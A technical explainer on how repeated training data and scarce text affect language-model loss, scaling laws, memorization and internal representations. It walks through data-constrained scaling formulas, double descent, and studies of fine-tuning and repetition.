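# How repeated training data and data scarcity change what a model represents internally

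## What are repeated data and internal representations?

Repeated training data are texts that a language model is trained on more than once. Repetition is becoming more common because computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of good text. Most research on repetition measures how well the trained model predicts new text. Fewer studies examine the model's internals to find out whether it has stored individual texts or the patterns that many texts share. The answer matters for understanding or overseeing a model by inspecting how it works inside.

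A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behavior) to make that token more likely. The gradient, a list of how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, determines the direction of the adjustment.

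Researchers score the predictions by their loss. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one tenth gives 2.30. Loss does not reach zero on ordinary prose because the next word is rarely certain. For *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on educational web pages. Their fitted loss curve leveled off at 2.365 nats per token, equivalent to a probability of about one in eleven for the correct token.

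Training loss is a model's loss on the text it learns from, and test loss is its loss on text that researchers hold back from training. If every training token is new, the two stay close together. When passages repeat, the model can overfit, meaning that training loss keeps falling because the model is learning those particular passages, while test loss stalls or rises.

How much text does a model need? Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give a plain account of the standard answer, the Chinchilla scaling law, which takes its name from a 2022 DeepMind model:

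L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains because language itself is unpredictable, the N term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the D term is the loss added by having too little text. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model means less training text. The split with the lowest loss, known as compute-optimal training, is conventionally about 20 tokens per parameter. Text and parameters then both grow as the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute calls for ten times as much text. The law assumes that none of the training text is repeated.

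### Tokens seen, unique tokens and passes

"Twenty tokens per parameter" is ambiguous when training text repeats, because it could count either unique tokens or all tokens seen. If U is the number of unique tokens, counting repeated text only once, and R is the number of epochs, or full passes over the data, then the model sees D = R × U tokens in total. For a model with N parameters, the tokens seen per parameter (D/N) equal R times the unique tokens per parameter (U/N).

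The table lists three runs. Chudnovsky and colleagues trained the two baselines without repeating data. The data-constrained run is the configuration that *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) predicts is best for a developer with only half a billion unique tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Unique tokens | Passes | Tokens seen per parameter | Unique tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
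| Compute-optimal, fresh data | 344 million | 6.9 billion | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Overtrained, fresh data | 34 million | 2.7 billion | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Data-constrained | 164 million | 0.5 billion | 5.3 | 16 | 3 |

The data-constrained run has only three distinct tokens per parameter, although the total number it sees per parameter, counting repeats, is close to typical. Because there is so little distinct data, the model has enough capacity to store its examples and can lower its training loss by doing so.

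Overtraining means training on more than 20 tokens per parameter, whether or not any of them repeat. Developers do it because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run afterwards than a large one. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, lists 15 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 3-70B, or more than 200 for each of its 70 billion parameters. If those tokens are mostly distinct, the model had plenty of data despite its long training. Chai and Xiong found that whether larger models tolerate repetition better or worse depends on which of these quantities an experimenter holds fixed, so a claim about how well they tolerate it means little unless it specifies which one was fixed.

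### How text comes to repeat

In the simplest case, a developer trains on the whole corpus several times, so every document repeats equally often. In another, most documents appear once and a small pool appears many times. This happens when developers deliberately show curated material more often, and when cleaning misses extra copies of popular pages. The pool's effect on the model depends on more than the number of repeated tokens. Chudnovsky and colleagues point out that a developer can use a tenth of the training budget on 1% of the corpus shown ten times, or on 0.01% of it shown a thousand times.

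Developers run deduplication software that removes identical and almost identical documents, but it misses paraphrases, translations, and pages built on one template. Whether these near-duplicates count as repetition depends partly on the model, according to Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. They reason that if the gradients from two documents push the parameters in the same direction, the model learns little new from the second.

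To test this, they took 1,000 web texts and altered each in several ways, including translating it into Chinese, French or German, swapping letters, removing words and alternating capitals. For models of various sizes, they compared the gradient from each altered version with the original's gradient using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They used pairs of unrelated English documents as a baseline. In weaker models, several kinds of altered text were no closer to the original than an unrelated English document was, because the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization. In stronger models, the gradients for versions of the same text were clearly aligned. The same change occurred during training, and larger models reached it in fewer steps.

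Kazdan and colleagues turn this into a formula for how many independent documents a corpus is really worth. Suppose n documents express K distinct meanings in equal shares, and let ρ be the typical gradient similarity between two versions of the same meaning. The effective number of documents is then about

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Ten million documents that express one million meanings are equivalent to about five million independent documents for a weak model with ρ = 0.1, and about 1.7 million for a stronger model with ρ = 0.5. For the stronger model, adding more rewordings of the same meanings could not raise that number above two million.

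Repetition in meaning gets worse as a corpus grows. Researchers converted some 190 million documents from an already deduplicated collection into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize meaning, and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbor. Up to about a million documents, the distance shrank along a regular trend as the collection grew. Beyond ten million, it shrank much faster. In a corpus written entirely by AI, the distance broke from the trend at about a tenth of the size.

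The gradient measurements are stronger evidence than the training experiments. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognize paraphrases, so they trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on exact copies instead, which they described as a worst case. The loss penalty from repetition grew with model size. It is therefore reasonable to infer that translations harm a large model's training as copies would, but the experiments did not test this directly. If the inference holds, the number of unique tokens in a dataset overstates how much distinct material a capable model has to learn from.

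### Representations, features and circuits

When a model reads "She lifted the cake out of the oven, and it was still" and predicts "warm", its activations at the word "still" are a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This list is the model's representation of the text so far, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

The arrow encodes many properties at once, such as that the passage concerns baking, that "it" refers to the cake, and that the cake has just been heated. Researchers call each of these properties a feature and usually picture it as a direction in the space. The further the arrow reaches in the "recently heated" direction, the more strongly the model represents the cake as recently heated.

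A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but ordinary text has far more properties worth tracking. A model can represent more of them by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. On a flat sheet, only two directions can be perpendicular, but five fit if they are 72 degrees apart. Neighboring directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so a strong signal along one also produces a weak signal along the next. This interference does little harm as long as the overlapping properties rarely occur together, as with mentions of cakes and tax law.

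A circuit is a set of components that computes something with features, which are what the model encodes. In the example, the circuit consists of components that link "it" back to "cake", others that carry the information about heat forward to the last word, and others that use that information to raise the probability of "warm".

Superposition makes the raw activations hard to read, because a single number may help represent baking, tax law and many other things. Researchers often address this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For the cake sentence, it might return "baking", "recently heated" and a handful of others, with every other entry at zero. The dictionary is an estimate, and its entries may not be the units the model uses. An entry also need not stand for a general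 property. In a model trained on limited data, a direction might stand for one recipe page that the model saw forty times, and toy models have shown directions that represent single training examples in this way.

### Two senses of memorization

Memorization here means storing information that is specific to training examples and does not help predict new ones. People often test for it by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it recites the rest word for word. Recitation is good evidence of memorization, but the test misses much of what a model memorizes.

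Suppose the recipe page is 100 tokens long. A model trained on everything except that page predicts it with a loss of 3 nats per token, while an otherwise identical model that also trained on the page has a loss of 2. The difference over the whole page is 100 nats, so the second model holds about 144 bits of information about this recipe. A recitation test would not detect this information, because the probability that the second model would produce the exact page when sampling one token at a time is e^−200, which is almost zero.

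The test can also be wrong in the opposite direction. A model that counts correctly from 1 to 200 may reproduce a training document exactly while using only a general rule. Famous quotations are an intermediate case, since memorizing them helps a model predict new documents that quote them.

### How scarce text is now

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the best-known forecast, estimates the effective stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and predicts that language models will use it up between 2026 and 2032. The median year is 2028, or about a year earlier if developers overtrain their largest models fivefold.

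"Effective" here means adjusted for quality and repetition. Villalobos and colleagues started with an estimate of roughly 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that only 10–40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to use, then multiplied the remainder by three to five to allow for training on it more than once. Because the forecast already includes repetition, unique text of good quality runs short sooner than the forecast date.

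Epoch AI's more recent *AI in 2030* says that public text could plausibly run out before 2027, at the early end of Epoch AI's original forecast range. It puts growth at 2.7 times a year for training datasets and four to five times a year for training compute. Other estimates of dataset growth range from 2.4 to 3.7 times a year, depending on the sample of models, whereas Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the stock of text grows by at most 10% a year. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in April 2025, used 36 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the effective stock. If datasets grow from that size by 2.4 to 3.7 times a year, they will match the effective stock between the end of 2026 and late 2027.

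Developers may never follow that trend to its end. Epoch AI expects images, video and AI-generated text to keep data from limiting training before 2030, and notes that training for reasoning needs much less human writing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that mixing synthetic text with real text can speed up pretraining five- to tenfold, but that there is no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully make up for a shortage of real text. The early crowding of meanings that Kazdan and colleagues found in an AI-written corpus is one reason to doubt that it can. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an expert panel also concluded in November 2026 that the scaling approach is running short of new, high-quality data.

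Chudnovsky and colleagues write that the high-quality public corpora used to train frontier models are already exhausted. Public text as a whole could still run out later, because the best-filtered part is much smaller. Scarcity also varies by domain and language. Lovelace and colleagues single out mathematics, code and less widely used languages. Even Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026).

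Developers vary in what they disclose about epochs. Villalobos and colleagues cite published model reports to give one to four as typical, but they also note that the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra did not report the size of their datasets, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the data was repeated. When the figures are public, outsiders can estimate it. For Galactica, Meta's 2022 model for scientific text, Epoch AI lists 110 billion tokens of data and 3.2 × 10^23 operations of training compute. Dividing the compute by six operations for each of the model's 120 billion parameters gives about 440 billion tokens processed in training, or four passes through the data. This figure is an average, and some documents may be repeated more often than others. Lovelace and colleagues note that developers of the open Olmo models repeat selected subsets more than the rest, so a model with a low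 overall epoch count may still have been trained on some documents many times.

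## What happens when a model trains on its whole corpus several times?

Training on a whole corpus a few times helps a model almost as much as training on the same amount of new text. Dozens of passes can make its predictions worse, and how soon that happens depends on the model's size and the training settings.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2023) is the usual reference point. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of the C4 web-text collection for up to 1,500 epochs, reshuffling the text after each epoch. In one group of runs, they held compute fixed and varied how much of the text was unique. The models trained for a single epoch had the lowest loss, but the differences were negligible up to four epochs, and scores on downstream tasks did not differ either.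 The common rule that four epochs are safe comes from this result.

When compute was not limited, far more repetition helped. With 100 million unique tokens, the compute-optimal single-epoch model had about 7 million parameters and a loss of 8.10. The best model reached a loss of 3.72, using 20 to 60 times more parameters and epochs and about 7,000 times the compute.

To predict such results, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Chinchilla law but replaced the number of tokens seen, D, with a smaller "effective" number:

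D′ = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of epochs, so R − 1 is the number of extra passes. R\* is a fitted constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. With few extra passes, D′ is close to U × R, and a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one. With many extra passes, D′ approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R\*). Parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for U unique tokens lose value in the same way.

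Lovelace and colleagues fitted the token part of this formula to two sets of runs and got R\* values of about 8 and 24. The table uses 15, for a model with 12 billion unique tokens.

| Passes | Tokens seen | Equivalent fresh tokens | Value of one more pass, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 billion | 45 billion | 79% |
| 10 | 120 billion | 93 billion | 53% |
| 40 | 480 billion | 179 billion | 7% |
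| 100 | 1.2 trillion | 192 billion | 0.1% |

### Why loss can rise

Under this formula, an extra pass can never make the model worse, even if it doesn't help, because D′ never shrinks. But in Muennighoff and colleagues' runs on 100 million tokens, every model's loss had risen by 200 epochs and then fell again, an example of double descent. They removed most of these runs before fitting the formula, and suggested that suitable regularization would prevent the rise.

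Lovelace and colleagues instead count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate charge for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law with every token treated as new. The last term is the overfitting penalty, which grows with the number of extra passes and the number of parameters per unique token. It is zero when R = 1. P is a fitted constant, 0.023 in the main experiments.

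For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, their fitted constants imply that going from one pass to eight lowers the third term by 0.83 nats and adds a penalty of 0.20, so the loss falls by about 0.63. Going from eight passes to sixteen lowers the third term by only 0.15 and adds another 0.23 to the penalty, so the loss rises by about 0.08.

This one added constant made a large difference to the fit. Among runs with more than one epoch, the older formula accounted for 58% of the variation in loss and the new one for 95%. A version with four constants reached 99%:

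penalty = P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

Here γ and κ let the number of unique tokens and the size of the model matter by different amounts. The fitted δ is about 1.7, so each extra pass does more damage than the one before. The law does not cover double descent, and Lovelace and colleagues fitted it only to models with at most about a billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs.

The penalty also helps explain why four epochs seemed to do so little harm. Fitted to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, P is only 0.0029, an eighth of its value in the newer experiments. At that value, three extra passes would add about 0.003 nats to the loss of a model with 4.2 billion parameters and 12 billion unique tokens. Four epochs is a fair summary of those runs, but a different training recipe or a larger model trained on the same data could give a different number.

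### Larger models or more passes?

When extra compute is available for a fixed corpus, Muennighoff and colleagues advise smaller models and more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues advise larger models and fewer epochs. To test their advice, Lovelace and colleagues trained the configuration that each scaling law predicted to be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the Chinchilla law predicted 700 million parameters and ten epochs, which gave a loss of 3.02. The Muennighoff formula predicted 950 million parameters and seven epochs, which gave 2.96. Lovelace and colleagues' own law predicted 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, which gave the lowest loss, 2.88.

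They attribute the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants, which Muennighoff and colleagues had borrowed from another group's runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the Muennighoff team's single-epoch results. Constants refitted to that team's data explained 99% and reversed the advice, favoring larger models and fewer epochs.

That may not settle the question at larger scales. Muennighoff and colleagues had also run a direct comparison with 25 billion unique tokens and about 300 times the compute of Lovelace and colleagues' largest test. A model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs reached a loss of 2.359, while one with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs reached 2.376. A gap of 0.017 between two runs is weak evidence, but refitting a formula does not change the measured losses.

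Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, offer a law with a different kind of overfitting term. In the notation used so far, it reads:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

The three parts of h stand for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, L₀ is ln(50,257), or 10.82 nats. The loss is near its floor E when h is small, and it approaches L₀ without passing it as h grows.

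The overfitting part of Bryant and Liu's law depends on model size and unique tokens but not on the number of passes. This is compatible with Lovelace and colleagues' law because the two laws predict different losses. Lovelace and colleagues recorded the loss at the end of training, while Bryant and Liu used the lowest loss at any point during training, assuming that a developer would keep the best checkpoint. A developer who can go back to an earlier checkpoint wastes only compute by training too long, but can still pick too large a model. Bryant and Liu tested their law on image recognition, a physics simulation, short stories and five published sets of language-model runs. It had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests that involved predicting runs with more compute or more data than the fitted runs.

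### Stronger regularization and ensembles

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticizes both laws because the experimenters kept settings such as the learning rate and weight decay the same at every scale, which leads to poor recommendations. Weight decay, which matters a great deal here, shrinks a model's weights during training and so discourages solutions that need large weights. This property also matters for grokking.

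When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, the fitted P fell from 0.023 to 0.007, which cuts the overfitting penalty, though not the total loss, by about 70%. For the 250-million-parameter example, the penalty for eight passes would fall from 0.20 nats to 0.06. For models trained for one epoch, the stronger setting gave a higher loss at every compute budget, so it helps only when there is enough compute to make overfitting the bigger problem. With 250 million unique tokens, the predicted crossover was at about 3.2 × 10^18 operations. At three times that budget, the best configuration with strong weight decay (a billion parameters, six epochs) reached a loss of 3.01, compared with 3.14 for the best with ordinary weight decay (3 billion parameters, two epochs).

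Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, went further and tuned the settings separately for each model size. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and ignored the cost of computing. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they had tuned its learning rate and number of epochs. Once they tuned weight decay as well, the best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual one, and larger models were always better. With N in billions of parameters, the loss followed

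L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

The first term is how much a larger model could still reduce the loss, and 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model. The usual recipe's best loss was 3.75. By this formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is within 0.04 nats of 3.43, so increasing size alone would help little.

Kim and colleagues got below that floor with ensembles. They trained several models on the same tokens, each with a different random starting point and data order, and averaged their log-probabilities:

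p(x) ∝ exp[(1/K) × Σ log pₖ(x)]

Here K is the number of models, and pₖ(x) is the probability that model k gives to text x. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The models that worked best in a large ensemble had trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single model, so each was more overfitted on its own.

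To explain why overfitted models combine so well, Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li in which any one of several features is enough to classify most examples. A single model tends to learn only one of these features, and separately trained models learn different ones. If this happens in language models, a model short of data leaves usable features unlearned, though loss measurements cannot confirm this.

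Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17, and that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. The 5.17 figure depends on several layers of extrapolation. With an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, they measured a gain equivalent to 3.75 times as much data. To compress an ensemble of eight models into one, they had the ensemble generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original tokens. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

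### Other ways to get more from the same text

The same procedure works even without an ensemble. Kim and colleagues generated text with one 300-million-parameter model, then trained a new model of the same size on both the real and the generated text. The new model did better than the first and roughly matched the 3.43 floor, although no outside information had entered the data. Other researchers generate new training text from the original documents, for instance by rephrasing them. Rephrasing may help less as models improve, because Kazdan and colleagues found that stronger models respond to versions of one text in similar ways. Adding a different kind of text can also help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective number of tokens, even on tasks in ordinary language.

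Diffusion language models are another response to data scarcity. They learn to fill in randomly masked tokens from the surrounding text, whereas ordinary language models predict the next token. Several groups had found that diffusion models cope better with repeated data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using 100 million unique tokens and models with 257 million parameters. The diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the second comparison does not show which model is better, but most of the diffusion model's earlier advantage came from weak regularization of the ordinary model.

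Masking still seems to have some value of its own. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on two versions of each text:

training loss = L(x) + λ × L(x̃)

Here x is the original text, x̃ is the same text with random tokens masked, and λ sets how much the masked version counts. They argue that masking helps because it makes it harder for the model to rely on details peculiar to one passage, but they prove this only for a simplified model of text. When added to strong weight decay, masking lowered the loss by about 0.006 nats for a model with 72 million parameters and 0.03 nats for one with 1.4 billion.

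Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as many unique tokens. They based the estimate on SoftQ, their five-constant law in which model size and unique data interact. In the Chinchilla law, cutting the data raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, it raised the loss of large models more, which agrees with the N/U ratio in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty.

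### Spacing the repeats

All these laws depend on how often text repeats, but not on the interval between exposures. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, propose that the interval matters. Using checkpoints of a 100-million-parameter model, they compared loss on text from earlier in training with loss on unseen text. The model's advantage on text it had seen was greatest about 0.15 billion tokens after training on it and had mostly disappeared after 1 to 5 billion. The curves of advantage against interval were nearly identical for checkpoints taken between 20 billion and 500 billion tokens into training.

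They define a "memorization window" as either the interval after which the model has largely forgotten a text or the amount of training after which scores on other tasks peak, whichever is smaller. Their rule is to keep the data in a fixed order and make each epoch at least as long as the window, so that a text returns only after the model has begun to forget it. In a run with epochs of 4 billion tokens, loss fell as fast as it did on fresh text.

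The main test is harder to interpret. Zuo and colleagues repeated 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics and lengthened the epoch by adding ordinary web text, so they repeated only part of the corpus. Scores on a mathematics test peaked at about 30 epochs when each epoch had 0.85 billion tokens, at about 125 with 0.95 billion, and at about 175 with 1.6 billion. Going from 0.85 to 0.95 billion lengthens the interval between repeats by only 12% but triples the amount of web text, so variety seems a likelier cause of that jump than spacing. Zuo and colleagues also found that training with 6% web text worked much better than training on mathematics alone, and concluded that spacing could not explain the improvement.

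If the window is similar for larger models, spacing would matter mainly for small collections. It would make little difference when a large corpus is repeated uniformly, because a pass over trillions of tokens is already many times longer than the window. We can't yet tell from a 100-million-parameter model whether large models forget as quickly.

### When many passes over few examples win

The advice to prefer new text can fail in fine-tuning, when developers further train a pretrained model on examples of the behavior they want. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) used examples in which another model had written out long chains of reasoning before its answers. They fixed the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied the number of distinct examples. Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored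 12 to 26 percentage points higher on tests of competition mathematics and graduate-level science after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200. They chose the learning rate that worked best for the single pass, so the comparison did not favor repetition.

Test scores improved as the number of epochs grew, even though these models were badly overfitted by the usual measure. Training loss approached zero, while loss on held-out reasoning examples rose substantially. Test scores leveled off at about the point where the model could predict almost every token of its training examples.

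Part of the explanation is that repetition apparently taught the models to finish their answers, which they must do to get them right. The models finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit after one epoch, but nearly 89% after 32 epochs.

The examples also did not need to teach much mathematics. Olmo3-7B did about as well when Kopiczko and colleagues trained it only on reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer. They suggest that fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already has, though they leave the mechanism open. Their suggestion fits an experiment in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), in which repetition mainly hindered learning of an artificial skill that the original model lacked.

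Repetition probably affects pretraining and reasoning fine-tuning differently mainly because of what the model has already learned. In pretraining, the corpus has to supply nearly everything the model will know about language and the world, so repeated text uses up training that could have covered something new. In reasoning fine-tuning, the model has already had that training, and a few hundred examples may be enough to establish a way of working. The measurements also differ. Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts the exact wording of someone else's reasoning, while the tests count only its final answers. A model that has settled into its own way of reasoning can get more answers right even as its held-out loss rises.

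Repetition helps only up to a point. With the same number of updates, the smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 29% after eight epochs and 12% after 128. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) confirms that eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000 in the same number of updates. Eight passes over all 20,000, with larger batches to keep the number of updates equal, did better still, so new examples remain useful. For fine-tuning on a broader range of tasks, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends adding new examples and staying near two epochs. In one case it reports, a model's score for following explicit instructions dropped from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

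Some damage from repeated data appears only after further training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, a model trained on repeated solutions showed no sign of damage in its test scores at the end of that stage. After further training on data unrelated to mathematics, it could no longer solve many problems it had solved before, and it lost more of them than a model trained on fresh solutions did.

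### What loss leaves out

Two models with similar average loss can also make different predictions, because the average covers many tokens. Xu and colleagues' largest models trained with and without masking differed by only 0.03 nats in average loss. Yet on 6.6% of the held-out tokens, the model trained with masking was better by at least one nat, meaning that it gave the correct token at least 2.7 times the probability. On another 5.4%, it was worse by at least one nat. Any two separately trained models would differ to some extent.

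Models with the same loss can have absorbed different amounts of information. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that amount by finding a short description that can recreate a model's behavior and measuring its length. A "student" model generates pieces of text, a "teacher" model trained on real data selects among them, and the student trains on the selections. Anyone who has the student's starting state and a record of the selections can rebuild the trained student. The record is short when the two models already make similar predictions, and its total length is roughly the area between their loss curves. At equal loss, larger models and ensembles had shorter descriptions than smaller models, despite having more parameters.

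Held-out loss combines the effects of different changes in the model into one number. A rise after the tenth epoch could come from the model storing thousands of individual pages, from damage to a circuit that it uses on all text, or from excessive confidence in predictions that are otherwise sound. Researchers have to examine the model's activations and weights to tell these causes apart.

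## Why does moderate repetition of a small subset do the most damage?

When a tenth of a model's training tokens come from repeated documents, a large pool of documents shown a few times does little harm, and a tiny pool shown many thousands of times usually does less harm than a medium-sized one. In the models researchers have tested, results were worst when each repeated document was shown roughly 100 to 1,400 times.

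Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) described this pattern in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, using models they trained at Anthropic. Each model saw 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a pool of repeated documents. The researchers kept that share fixed and varied the size of the pool, so documents in a smaller pool were repeated more times. They measured loss on text that contained none of the repeated documents.

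A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, was shown about 100 times and so made up about a tenth of the training tokens. Its test loss rose almost to that of a 340-million-parameter model trained on fresh text. Hernandez and colleagues summarize this as a halving of the model's effective size, which is much worse than if the model had never seen the repeated text.

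The damaging range of repeat counts depends on model size. With about 120 repeats, models below 100 million parameters performed almost normally, and models with around a billion parameters suffered the most damage. With about 1,200 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed only as well as models 0.55 times their size trained on fresh text, while for a billion-parameter model the figure was 0.8. Testing a repeat count on a small model can therefore miss damage that would appear in a larger one.

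Some of the damage also persisted after further training. A model pretrained on 90% repeated text quickly forgot that text during fine-tuning on Python code. It still did worse than a model trained on Python from scratch, and the gap was equivalent to dividing its parameter count by 1.6.

### Double descent

Hernandez and colleagues explain the pattern as a case of double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and falls again. A model predicts worst when it can only just fit its data. For example, a curve with three adjustable coefficients can follow the general trend of ten noisy points. With ten coefficients, only one curve passes through all ten points, and it may have to swing wildly between them. With a thousand coefficients, countless curves do, and common fitting methods tend to pick a fairly smooth one.

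In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed that test error falls, rises and then falls again as neural networks grow larger, and also as they train for longer. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that training loss is typically close to zero near the start of the second fall.

The repeated-data models fit this description. When 90% of the training tokens were repeats, the 800-million-parameter model's test loss fell, rose midway through training and fell again. When 50% were repeats, the loss went through a long plateau instead of rising. Both the rise and the plateau came as the model's loss on the repeated pool approached zero, meaning it had nearly memorized the pool.

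This timing would explain why moderate repetition does the most damage. All the runs stop after the same number of tokens. If the pool is large, training ends before the model has memorized it. If the pool is tiny, the model memorizes it early and has most of the run left to recover. If the pool is medium-sized, training ends before the model has recovered from memorizing it.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models scale. Those studies mostly use fresh text, so their models never come close to fitting the training set exactly. Even with heavy repetition, test loss may not fall a second time. In *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, Fraij and Dauncey (2025) trained models for up to 50 epochs on about 300,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Test loss began to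 show a peak across model sizes after 21 epochs, but it stayed high in the widest models. The evidence that loss first rises is therefore stronger than the evidence that it then recovers, although the recovery is clearer in toy models and in the runs with 90% repeated text.

### Why training can favor memorizing

Why would training make a model worse on 90% of its data in order to memorize the other 10%? Hernandez and colleagues answer with rough numbers. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, one with 400 million has about 2.2, and fully memorized text has a loss of zero. If memorizing the repeated tenth does as much harm to other predictions as halving the model, the average training loss is

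0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so gradient descent, which lowers average training loss, can favor the change. Memorizing lowers the average only if loss on the remaining text stays below a limit, which depends on how much of the data is repeated. The limit is 2.22 for a 10% share and 2.06 for a 3% share. This is consistent with the experiments, in which repeating a 3% share did at most as much damage as a 1.15-fold cut in model size.

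Such a trade would lower training loss, but the arithmetic doesn't show that the model has to make it. If the model memorized the pool and kept its loss on everything else at 2.0, its average loss would be 1.8, which is lower still. Something must stop the model from doing both, and Hernandez and colleagues suspect that it is capacity, the amount of information a model can store. On this view, a pool in the damaging range is small enough to memorize but large enough to take up much of that capacity.

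### The cost in compute

An 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens has 125 training tokens per parameter, about six times the compute-optimal number, and smaller models in the same experiment have even more. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with training budgets that grew with the model. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. They again drew a tenth of the tokens from a repeated pool, and varied the repeat count from 1 to as high as 20,000.

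The completed runs cover 25 combinations of model size and training length. In each combination, the highest loss was 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a matching model trained on fresh text, with a median of 3.1%. It was only 0.7% to 2.7% above the higher end of each curve, so at extreme repeat counts the loss often fell only part of the way back. Each setting was trained only once, so a 1% difference in one curve could be chance. The peak recurs across model sizes and training lengths, which is better evidence than any one curve.

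A few percent sounds minor, but late in training even a small reduction in loss takes a great deal of compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues convert the damage into compute-equivalent loss, the share of the training compute that repetition in effect wastes. They start with a law fitted to compute-optimal runs without repetition, where C is the number of arithmetic operations:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

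Solving for C gives C\*, the compute that a fresh-data run would need to reach a given loss L:

C\*(L) = [664,700/(L − 2.365)]^(1/0.317)

compute-equivalent loss = 1 − C\*(L)/C

The 344-million-parameter model used about 1.42 × 10^19 operations. For that much compute, the law predicts a loss of 2.929 on fresh data, which is 0.564 above the floor of 2.365. At the worst repeat count, the loss was roughly 3.005, or 0.640 above the floor. A fresh-data run could have reached the same loss with (0.564/0.640)^(1/0.317), or about 67%, of the compute, so the repetition was equivalent to losing about 33% of the compute.

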